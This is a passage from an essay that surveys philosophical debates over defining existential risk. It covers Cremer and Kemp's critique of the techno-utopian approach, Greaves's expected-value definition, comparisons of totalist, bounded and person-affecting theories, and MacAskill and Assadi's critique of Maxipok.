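The fourth objection is that apparent neutrality can hide values, sometimes even from the researcher who holds them. Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's openness about his transhumanism in this respect, because readers who know an author's values can allow for them. But a researcher can use an open definition and still state which values led them to classify an outcome as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp recommend this transparency themselves, so their objection is to leaving values unstated, which an author can correct without changing the definition.

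Finally, they find the definitions too vague for a risk assessment that others could replicate, because it is unclear how much potential humanity must lose and how sure we must be that the loss is permanent. Ord left the threshold open deliberately, and many useful concepts are imprecise. Definitions of a global catastrophe also have arbitrary thresholds, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, and Cremer and Kemp concede that any inclusive definition will need some ambiguity.

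The vagueness does cause confusion when someone estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe. Ord puts it at one in six over the next hundred years, which journalists have repeatedly reported as the chance of extinction. Someone who disagrees with his estimate may disagree about the risk from engineered viruses, or only about what counts as losing our potential, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

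### A billion years without progress

Cremer and Kemp imagine humans living sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress, a larger version of the contented village that Torres described soon afterwards. Under Bostrom's definition, such a future is an existential catastrophe, and so is a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp say this makes both "worst-case outcomes", and that many people would find it unintuitive to treat them as morally equivalent.

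But things can share a category without being equally bad, as theft and murder are both crimes. Bostrom's definition sets a threshold and does not rank the outcomes that cross it.

Adding totalism makes extinction and the billion-year society look nearly equivalent. With a billion members at any time, the society matches Bostrom's Earth-only estimate of 10¹⁶ lives, or about 10¹⁸ years of life. That is only 10⁻¹⁶ of the 10³⁴ years he thinks space settlement could bring, so the society falls almost as far short of the best possible future as extinction does. A totalist would still far prefer the society to extinction, because it contains ten quadrillion more lives.

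Bostrom's Maxipok rule removes even that preference, because it ranks choices only by their chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Suppose humanity can either guarantee the billion-year society or take a gamble with a 10% chance of a flourishing, technologically mature future and a 90% chance of extinction. The billion-year society counts as an existential catastrophe, so Maxipok favours the gamble. Cremer and Kemp are wrong that the definition makes the billion-year society and extinction equivalent, but anyone who strictly follows Maxipok will act as if they were.

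### How many people share these values?

Cremer and Kemp think few people in the world would accept the techno-utopian approach. In one survey of philosophers, 23.6% identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their outcomes, and total utilitarians can be only a fraction of those. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, the 760 respondents had a median age in the early thirties, and 90% were male.

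Neither figure is strong evidence about the public. Philosophers disagree so widely that almost any single moral theory would look unrepresentative among them. The 2007 survey describes the members of a transhumanist organisation, but doesn't measure how many other people would agree with its ideas. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many would.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. The first step, from no deaths to 80%, is the worse one if extinction is bad mainly because of the deaths, while the second, from 80% to 100%, is worse if extinction is bad mainly because humanity loses its future. The table gives the share of participants who judged the second step worse,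 among those who had ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst.

| What the researchers told participants | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 23% | 19% |
| Consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survival leads to a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

Without prompting, most people do not see extinction as longtermists do, but many come closer to that view once they think about the future. It is hard to say which of these answers represents their values. The wording of the last condition also matters, because it described a world without war, crime or depression, which people can welcome without being transhumanists. In a separate American sample, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer, 4.45 on a seven-point scale, was close to neutral, so there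 was little enthusiasm for totalism. None of these questions was about a contented plateau, the case that most divides critics from defenders.

In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) ran five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants considered preventing extinction a priority for society and thought it deserved far more resources. In the peer-reviewed version, the median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century is 5%. These findings fit Cremer and Kemp's view that people with different values can agree about extinction, but they don't show whether people would agree about outcomes less severe than extinction.

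Cremer and Kemp accept that a moral view can be both unpopular and correct, but they worry about a small group acting on one uncertain view while its influence grows. They note that a report by the UN Secretary-General had taken up the idea of existential risk, and that a think tank was passing the field's advice to the British government.

### From definition to policy

According to Cremer and Kemp, these values also shape what researchers recommend. Ord's best guess for the risk of extinction from natural causes is at most 0.05% per century, so nearly all of his one-in-six estimate comes from human activity, and much of that from new technology. Yet Cremer and Kemp find that the main texts usually dismiss stopping a dangerous technology as infeasible or undesirable. These texts instead recommend "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and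 slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can predict and steer technology so precisely. They also reject the idea that progress is unstoppable, citing a 1976 treaty that seems to have curtailed research into weather modification as a weapon.

Cremer and Kemp describe the techno-utopian approach as a trap. Either humanity develops technologies so dangerous that it needs surveillance everywhere, or it stops developing them and suffers the catastrophe of stagnation. But by Bostrom's definition, stopping is a catastrophe only if it is permanent. A long moratorium need not be permanent, and Bostrom's astronomical waste argument implies that even a very long delay is worthwhile if it makes humanity safer. Researchers who oppose a moratorium on AI may think it unworkable or want the technology, but Bostrom's definition gives them no reason to oppose it.

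Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a surveillance system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officers can intervene before someone uses a technology that could devastate civilisation. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that some people read this as a thought experiment, but note that Bostrom published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. They fear that governments would use existential risk as an excuse for emergency powers, as the United States used the nuclear threat to justify giving the president sole power to launch nuclear weapons.

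This danger is real, but the word "potential" is not its main source, so limiting the definition of existential risk to extinction would not remove it. Astronomical stakes make extreme measures easier to justify, as Torres had warned, but a government that fears the death of everyone alive already has an excuse for emergency powers. Cremer and Kemp say that any approach to existential risk could fall into the hands of security agencies.

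### Separate inquiries and citizen deliberation

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four inquiries. *Extinction ethics* concerns how bad human extinction would be, and why. *Existential ethics* compares different forms of society and different futures, which provides a basis for defining an existential catastrophe. Research on *catastrophic risks* covers the causes and probability of global catastrophes, and research on *extinction risks* covers what contributes to the probability of extinction. The two ethical inquiries are mainly philosophical, while the other two are suited to scientific analysis.

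This division would let an epidemiologist estimate the chance that an engineered virus kills everyone without taking a view on posthumans. It helps less with a permanent world tyranny that leaves most people alive, because estimating its likelihood requires first settling which regimes count, a question for existential ethics. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject, which is easier than agreeing on humanity's potential. They do not expect a complete separation, because deciding whether a safety measure is proportionate requires both facts and values.

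Cremer and Kemp propose that citizens' assemblies deliberate on policies for reducing risk, and that a wider group of ordinary citizens would have to approve them. They argue that humanity's future is a communal project, that diverse groups solve problems more accurately than uniform groups of individually better problem-solvers, and that citizens would block extreme measures. They say a diverse public would be unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a minute improvement in the chance of an intergalactic utopia.

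The argument about extreme measures is the most persuasive because it depends only on citizens not wanting to be sacrificed, not on their wisdom about the distant future. The argument from accuracy works better for facts than for values. People who dispute whether stagnation is a catastrophe disagree about what a correct answer would look like, so it is unclear what a diverse group would be more accurate about. Democracy is also an imperfect safeguard, since Cremer and Kemp's own example of concentrated control over nuclear weapons comes from a democracy.

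A commenter on Cremer's post complained that the paper ignores the difficulty of including future generations, who cannot vote. This gap is serious because many participants in experiments by Schubert and colleagues gave weight to the long term only after being prompted. Deliberation could provide that prompt, but the outcome might then depend on who describes the future to the assembly and how they describe it.

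### Reception and the 2024 version

The published text was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen as likely sceptics. In the post, Cremer writes that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some reviewers told them that the techno-utopian approach does not exist, or at least does not dominate. According to Cremer, the same people tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. She did not know whether the fear was justified.

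Several funders responded in the comments. William MacAskill said he was sorry about what Cremer and Kemp had gone through and offered to help fund critical work. Another grantmaker wrote that the paper would not count against them or their institutions, and a third said that whoever had warned of upset funders did not speak for Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field. These assurances came after publication, so they do not show that the earlier fear was unreasonable. In 2023 a forum post, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, still cited the episode as a reason to distrust promises to welcome critics. The way people treated Cremer and Kemp does not affect whether their arguments are sound.

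The commenter who made the most substantial criticism accepted the paper's description of the techno-utopian approach but called the paper poorly argued. They thought it tried to cover too much, often asserted a conclusion with only a citation or two, and ignored defenders' likely replies. The complaint about breadth is fair, since the paper covers definitions, risk models, expected value, emergency powers and democratic theory in fewer than thirty pages. Kemp later took part in an exercise on the field's future, from which Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023) concluded, in *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*, that the community needs ways to resolve conflicts and more reflection on what it is trying to achieve.

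Cremer and Kemp (2024) changed little in *Democratising Risk* when it became a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*. They expanded existential ethics to include how to structure societies in the present, and moved the advice to start with dystopias from a footnote into the main text. They still do not explain how to represent future generations.

In a new list of highlights, Cremer and Kemp strengthen their central claim, writing that defining existential risk by a loss of value "invariably ties the field to a particular group's value system". Yet in the chapter itself they still describe Ord's definition as "value-agnostic", at least in theory. To justify "invariably", they would have to show that no definition in terms of value could be acceptable across many moral theories. Their five objections do not show this, because they concern existing definitions and how people have used them.

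## Attempts to define existential risk without relying on one theory of value, 2022 to 2026

Cremer and Kemp's claim that a definition based on value always favours one group's values is hard to assess without an exact definition to test it on. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) built such a definition from simpler candidates and showed where each candidate fails.

### From extinction to something wider

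Greaves starts by defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, then revises the definition. Like Bostrom, she counts only premature extinction. Like Torres, she does not treat evolution into another species as a disaster in itself, and she does not count a move to another planet as a disaster either. Her revised definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

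Greaves classes this definition as purely descriptive because it uses no evaluative concepts, but values guided her corrections. She replaced the human species with intelligent, sentient life because she thinks intelligence and sentience are what make humans special. Someone who cares about humanity in particular would not have made that change.

The definition also leaves out much of what worries researchers, because many of the outcomes they fear would not cause humanity to die out early. A nuclear war might reduce the survivors to subsistence for good, a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world, or extreme climate change might permanently shrink the population that the Earth can support.

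Philosophers also dispute whether premature extinction would be very bad. Totalists think so, but it is less clear what person-affecting views imply. People who give much more weight to suffering than to happiness may not regret extinction, and some think it would be good on balance because of what humans do to other animals. Greaves expects even these people could use a broader concept, and that they would probably count permanent tyranny as a catastrophe.

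Greaves defines the broader concept by using extinction as a benchmark, so an existential catastrophe is any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This works only if premature extinction is enormously bad, which she assumes for simplicity. The critics could fairly say that the definition still depends on a contested value judgement, but that judgement now only sets how bad an event must be to count. People who reject it can use another benchmark, though Greaves leaves open what that should be.

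### What "potential" amounts to

Greaves considers three readings of "potential". One is the value of the best future that remains possible. But suppose a global dictatorship takes over and has a 1% chance of falling. The best future is still possible, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential, although its prospects are terrible. If the reading is taken literally, even extinction would not be a loss of potential, because a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity.

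Alternatively, "potential" could mean how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this too, because it would leave out many of the scenarios people fear, which are catastrophes precisely because humanity would not follow that course.

That leaves expected value, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already used to handle such dictatorships. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, is equivalent to expected value, and that it would be less confusing to drop the word from the official definition. Her own version can be written as an inequality. Let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) its expected value if event C happened, and E(X) its expected value if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if the loss is permanent and

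E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

Greaves uses the words "if event C happened" to ask what the event would cause, not what we would infer from learning that it had happened. For example, the subjects of a dictatorship might discover, years after it took power, that it is impossible to overthrow. The discovery would be terrible news, but it would not cause the catastrophe, which happened when the regime took over.

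The requirement of permanence is more open to dispute. Greaves describes a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them all, and dies, after which life returns to normal. This could reduce expected value as much as extinction would, but she excludes the case because it is unrealistic and researchers worry about lasting losses. Someone mainly concerned with suffering might prefer to include it.

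The inequality does not define what makes a future good, so each person can apply their own theory of value, as a pluralist reading of "potential" requires. The drawback is that people with different theories will have different lists of catastrophes.

Greaves doubts that a descriptive definition would avoid this, though Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to her that one might have advantages. People who disagree about values could use a descriptive definition to agree on which events are existential catastrophes, but they would still disagree about how bad those events are. With an evaluative definition, they would agree on how bad a catastrophe is but disagree about which events qualify. She sees no clear reason to prefer either kind of disagreement. For scientific work, she suggests keeping the concept evaluative and studying particular events separately in more neutral terms, which resembles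 Cremer and Kemp's division of the field.

She may be too even-handed here. To compare probability estimates, two people need to be estimating the same thing, so it is better to agree on the events first and argue afterwards about how bad they are.

### The same futures under three theories of value

If ten billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, and each lives for 100 years, there will be 10¹⁷ lives. Bostrom's estimate for a civilisation of computer-based minds spread across space is equivalent to about 10⁵² lives of the same length. For simplicity, every good life here has a value of 1 and every miserable life a value of −1.

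A totalist adds these up, so the Earth-bound society, with 10¹⁷ lives out of a possible 10⁵², loses all but one part in 10³⁵ of the value. The low probability of the larger future barely changes this result. Even if that future had only a one in 10³⁰ chance, it would still contribute 10²² lives in expectation, a hundred thousand times as many as the Earth-bound society.

The result is different if value has a low upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, motivate this view with a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people living free and wonderfully happy lives. They find it intuitive that no future could be good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. The function tanh can represent such a view, since it rises almost in a straight line at first and then levels off at 1. If the value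 of N good lives is tanh(N ÷ 5×10¹⁶), the Earth-bound society scores 0.96 and the vast future scores 1, so humanity would lose only about 4% of the possible value by staying on Earth.

On a person-affecting view, the Earth-bound society is no worse for having fewer members. People now alive might miss out on life-extending technology, but that loss would affect billions of people rather than 10⁵².

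| Future | Totalism | Low upper limit on value | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast future in space, 10⁵² good lives | 10⁵² | 1 | The extra lives are not a benefit to anyone who would otherwise miss them |
| Earth-bound society, 10¹⁷ good lives | 10¹⁷ | 0.96 | No loss from the smaller population |
| Immediate extinction | 0 | 0 | Ten billion living people die early |
| Permanent tyranny, 10¹⁷ miserable lives | −10¹⁷ | −2 | Up to 10¹⁷ people suffer |

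The −2 in the table is based on the assumption that the badness of bad lives adds up without limit. MacAskill and Assadi find this plausible because a hell ten times larger seems about ten times worse. The person-affecting entry for tyranny is based on the assumption, shared by many who hold that view, that a miserable life is bad for the person who lives it even if they would not otherwise have existed.

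Permanent tyranny is at least as bad as extinction in every column. For the totalist the difference is negligible beside 10⁵², but on the person-affecting view tyranny could have ten million times as many victims as extinction. A definition limited to extinction would therefore leave out the outcome these theories most strongly agree is bad. But this agreement depends on how bad the regime is. If its subjects' lives were dull but still worth living, a strict person-affecting view would count only the harm to people alive at the takeover, while a totalist would treat the regime much like the Earth-bound society.

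The theories disagree about the contented society, and even the limited-value verdict depends heavily on the scale of the function. If the scale is a thousand times larger, so that value levels off only at much larger populations, the society keeps just 0.2% of the possible value. A bounded theory therefore rates the society favorably only if the bound is low.

Greaves's definition also requires a catastrophe to be an event, so even a totalist might not have to say that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it simply never settles space. She notes that one could call settling space a hugely good event while holding that the failure ever to do so is arguably not an event, and so not a catastrophe. But an event that made settlement much less likely, such as an irrevocable ban, could still count as an existential catastrophe.

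### Does concern about existential risk depend on totalism?

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that some rivals of totalism give similar practical advice. Totalism is "additive", meaning that the value of a world is the sum of what each life contributes. Average utilitarianism is non-additive because it ranks worlds by average well-being. If ten billion people have a well-being of 1, an average utilitarian would rather raise them all to 2 than create any number of new people at 1.5, because the new people cannot bring the average above 1.5.

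If there is also a "background population" of 10²⁰ beings with an average well-being of 0, who exist whatever we choose, then raising the ten billion to 2 lifts the overall average to only 0.0000000002. Creating 10¹⁷ people at 1.5 lifts it to about 0.0015. The background is so large that the new people barely change the total population, so the average rises almost in proportion to their number.

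Tarsney and Thomas prove that average utilitarianism, views on which extra lives have diminishing value, and many egalitarian views all approach additive views in this way. Several conditions apply:

- The background population must be large enough for the particular choice and theory. In the 2020 draft of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, they give an exact threshold for average utilitarianism but explain that none exists for diminishing-value views in general.
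- The background's average well-being must stay fixed as it grows, or for egalitarian views its whole distribution of well-being.
- For average and diminishing-value views, adding people is good only if they are better off than the background average. If future people would be worse off than that, these views count against creating them.
- The theory must rank worlds only by how many individuals live at each level of well-being. Person-affecting views also care who those individuals are, so the result does not cover them.

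Even some egalitarian views are exceptions. One gives each better-off person a geometrically smaller weight, so it approaches an extreme priority for the worst off instead.

The real background population may well be large. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6×10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, or about 10¹³ if each is weighted by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons. Counting all vertebrates gives at least 5×10²⁰. They then assume that 10¹⁷ future people would be twice as well off as we are, that the background average is 0 and that the risk of catastrophe is 50%. On these assumptions, they calculate that an average utilitarian who ignores the background should give up 1% of the present generation's well-being to secure those future lives only if this cuts the risk by at least 1 in 200. With 10¹³ background lives, a cut of 1 in 400,000 is enough, and with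 10²⁰, a cut of 1 in 2 billion.

Counting background lives makes concern about extinction more robust, but it also leads average utilitarians to agree with totalists that staying on Earth forfeits almost everything, which is the verdict critics find hardest to accept. Without background lives, an average utilitarian sees no difference between an Earth-bound society of 10¹⁷ lives and a vast future of 10⁵² equally happy ones. With 10²⁰ background lives at welfare 0 and future lives at 2, the Earth-bound society brings the overall average to about 0.002, while the vast future brings it to nearly 2.

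One could avoid this by evaluating only the part of the universe that our actions can affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the appealing idea of making the world as a whole better, and that people at different times who accept the same theory could then work against each other. Both objections have force, but it is also odd for the importance of human survival to depend on how many small mammals died millions of years ago. Someone drawn to average utilitarianism may take that result as a reason to revise the theory.

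Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, avoid theories of population. They consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, and count only how much citizens will pay to reduce their own risk of death, as cost-benefit analysis already does. From Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they derive a 17% risk over a century and about 1.85% over a decade.

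They propose that the United States spend less than $400 billion over ten years on measures including better vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens and AI safety research. If these cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans alive today, so the benefits would exceed the cost even without counting future generations.

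The argument's weak point is its estimate of risk. Shulman and Thornley treat Ord's 10% for AI as the chance that five billion people die, but Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes where humanity loses control but most people survive. Their assumed reduction of a tenth of a percentage point is also their own judgement, although they think half a point is more likely. However, they may understate the benefits, because they leave out preventing smaller disasters and saving lives abroad.

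Shulman and Thornley's argument supports much, but not all, of what longtermists want, and it does not require anyone to share longtermist values. Refuges in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation would save hardly anyone now alive, so Shulman and Thornley would fund them only to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future. They calculate that $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. They also reject policies that impose extreme sacrifices on the living for tiny reductions in existential risk, arguing that no democracy could sustain them. Their analysis does not depend on treating a contented, technologically modest society as a catastrophe.

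### Maxipok and the futures in between

Even people who accept longtermism may object to Bostrom's Maxipok rule, which ranks choices only by their chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue that following the rule can make the future worse.

In their example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, which would lower the value of the future by 5%. Let a future without the government be worth 1 if humanity survives. Refusing the government then has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and accepting it has 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. Someone following maxipok would still accept the government, because only survival counts under that rule.

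MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects. The government's "existential impact", which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe, is +0.01. Its "trajectory impact", which comes from changing how good the future is if humanity avoids catastrophe, is −0.05. The government would be worth having only if the original risk were above 5%.

Maxipok would be safe to follow if trajectory impacts were always small. Given some modest further assumptions, they would be if futures were either very good or nearly worthless and nothing we did could produce one in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy and examine three arguments for it.

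They consider three arguments that could support Maxipok. The first is that every decent civilisation eventually discovers what is good and pursues it. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid finding out. The second is that value has a low upper limit, so almost any surviving civilisation comes close to it. But if badness has no matching limit, bad futures can still differ enormously from one another, and even a tiny chance of a cosmic hell could make human survival bad in expectation. That would favour extinction, the opposite of what Maxipok recommends. The third is that the best use of matter and energy is thousands of times better than nearly any other, so every future that fails to find it is almost worthless. They take no position on this, but point out that different groups might control different parts of space and use them differently,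 producing futures of every intermediate value.

MacAskill and Assadi think that events other than catastrophes could have permanent effects, although a defender could say that those effects fade over time. They think that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and that the first groups to claim distant star systems might be able to hold them forever. They consider such a lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. They therefore recommend working on any "grand challenge" that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, such as the rights of digital minds or the way nations divide up space.

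Some readers objected that Maxipok cannot be false because Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, which should be judged by whether people who follow it do better than people who follow some other rule. One counterexample cannot settle that. The objection is a good defence of Bostrom, who also wrote that the concept of existential risk is less useful when futures vary continuously in value, but it does not defend people who treat existential risk as the only thing that matters.

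Another objection is that MacAskill and Assadi refute a needlessly strong form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most lasting mistakes would eliminate over 90% of the future's value and therefore be existential catastrophes themselves, which would make cases like the world government rare. Neither side has much evidence about how common such cases are. A more practical worry is that rival powers can agree not to destroy the world far more easily than they can agree on which values to make permanent, so a cruder goal may achieve more.

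The world-government case supports Cremer and Kemp's warning that efforts to reduce existential risk could justify excessive state power, and it shows that such measures can be a mistake even by longtermist standards. It also supports their complaint that a single category hides important differences between outcomes.

But a totalist who gave up Maxipok would still trade the Earth-bound society for the gamble that Maxipok favours, a 10% chance of the vast future and otherwise extinction, because the gamble is worth 10⁵¹ lives in expectation and the society only 10¹⁷. With the low upper limit used above, the society is worth 0.96 and the gamble 0.10. The choice therefore depends on the theory of value, and MacAskill and Assadi do not ask their readers to give up totalism.

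They also do not answer Torres's objection to weighing living people against astronomical numbers of possible ones. Cremer and Kemp's question about who should decide becomes more pressing, because people with very different values can work together to prevent extinction, but anyone trying to improve what gets locked in has to say which values and institutions are better. MacAskill and Assadi recommend dispersing power and encouraging widespread moral reflection before anything becomes permanent. Cremer and Kemp could welcome both, but would want the public to have a say in the decisions that follow.
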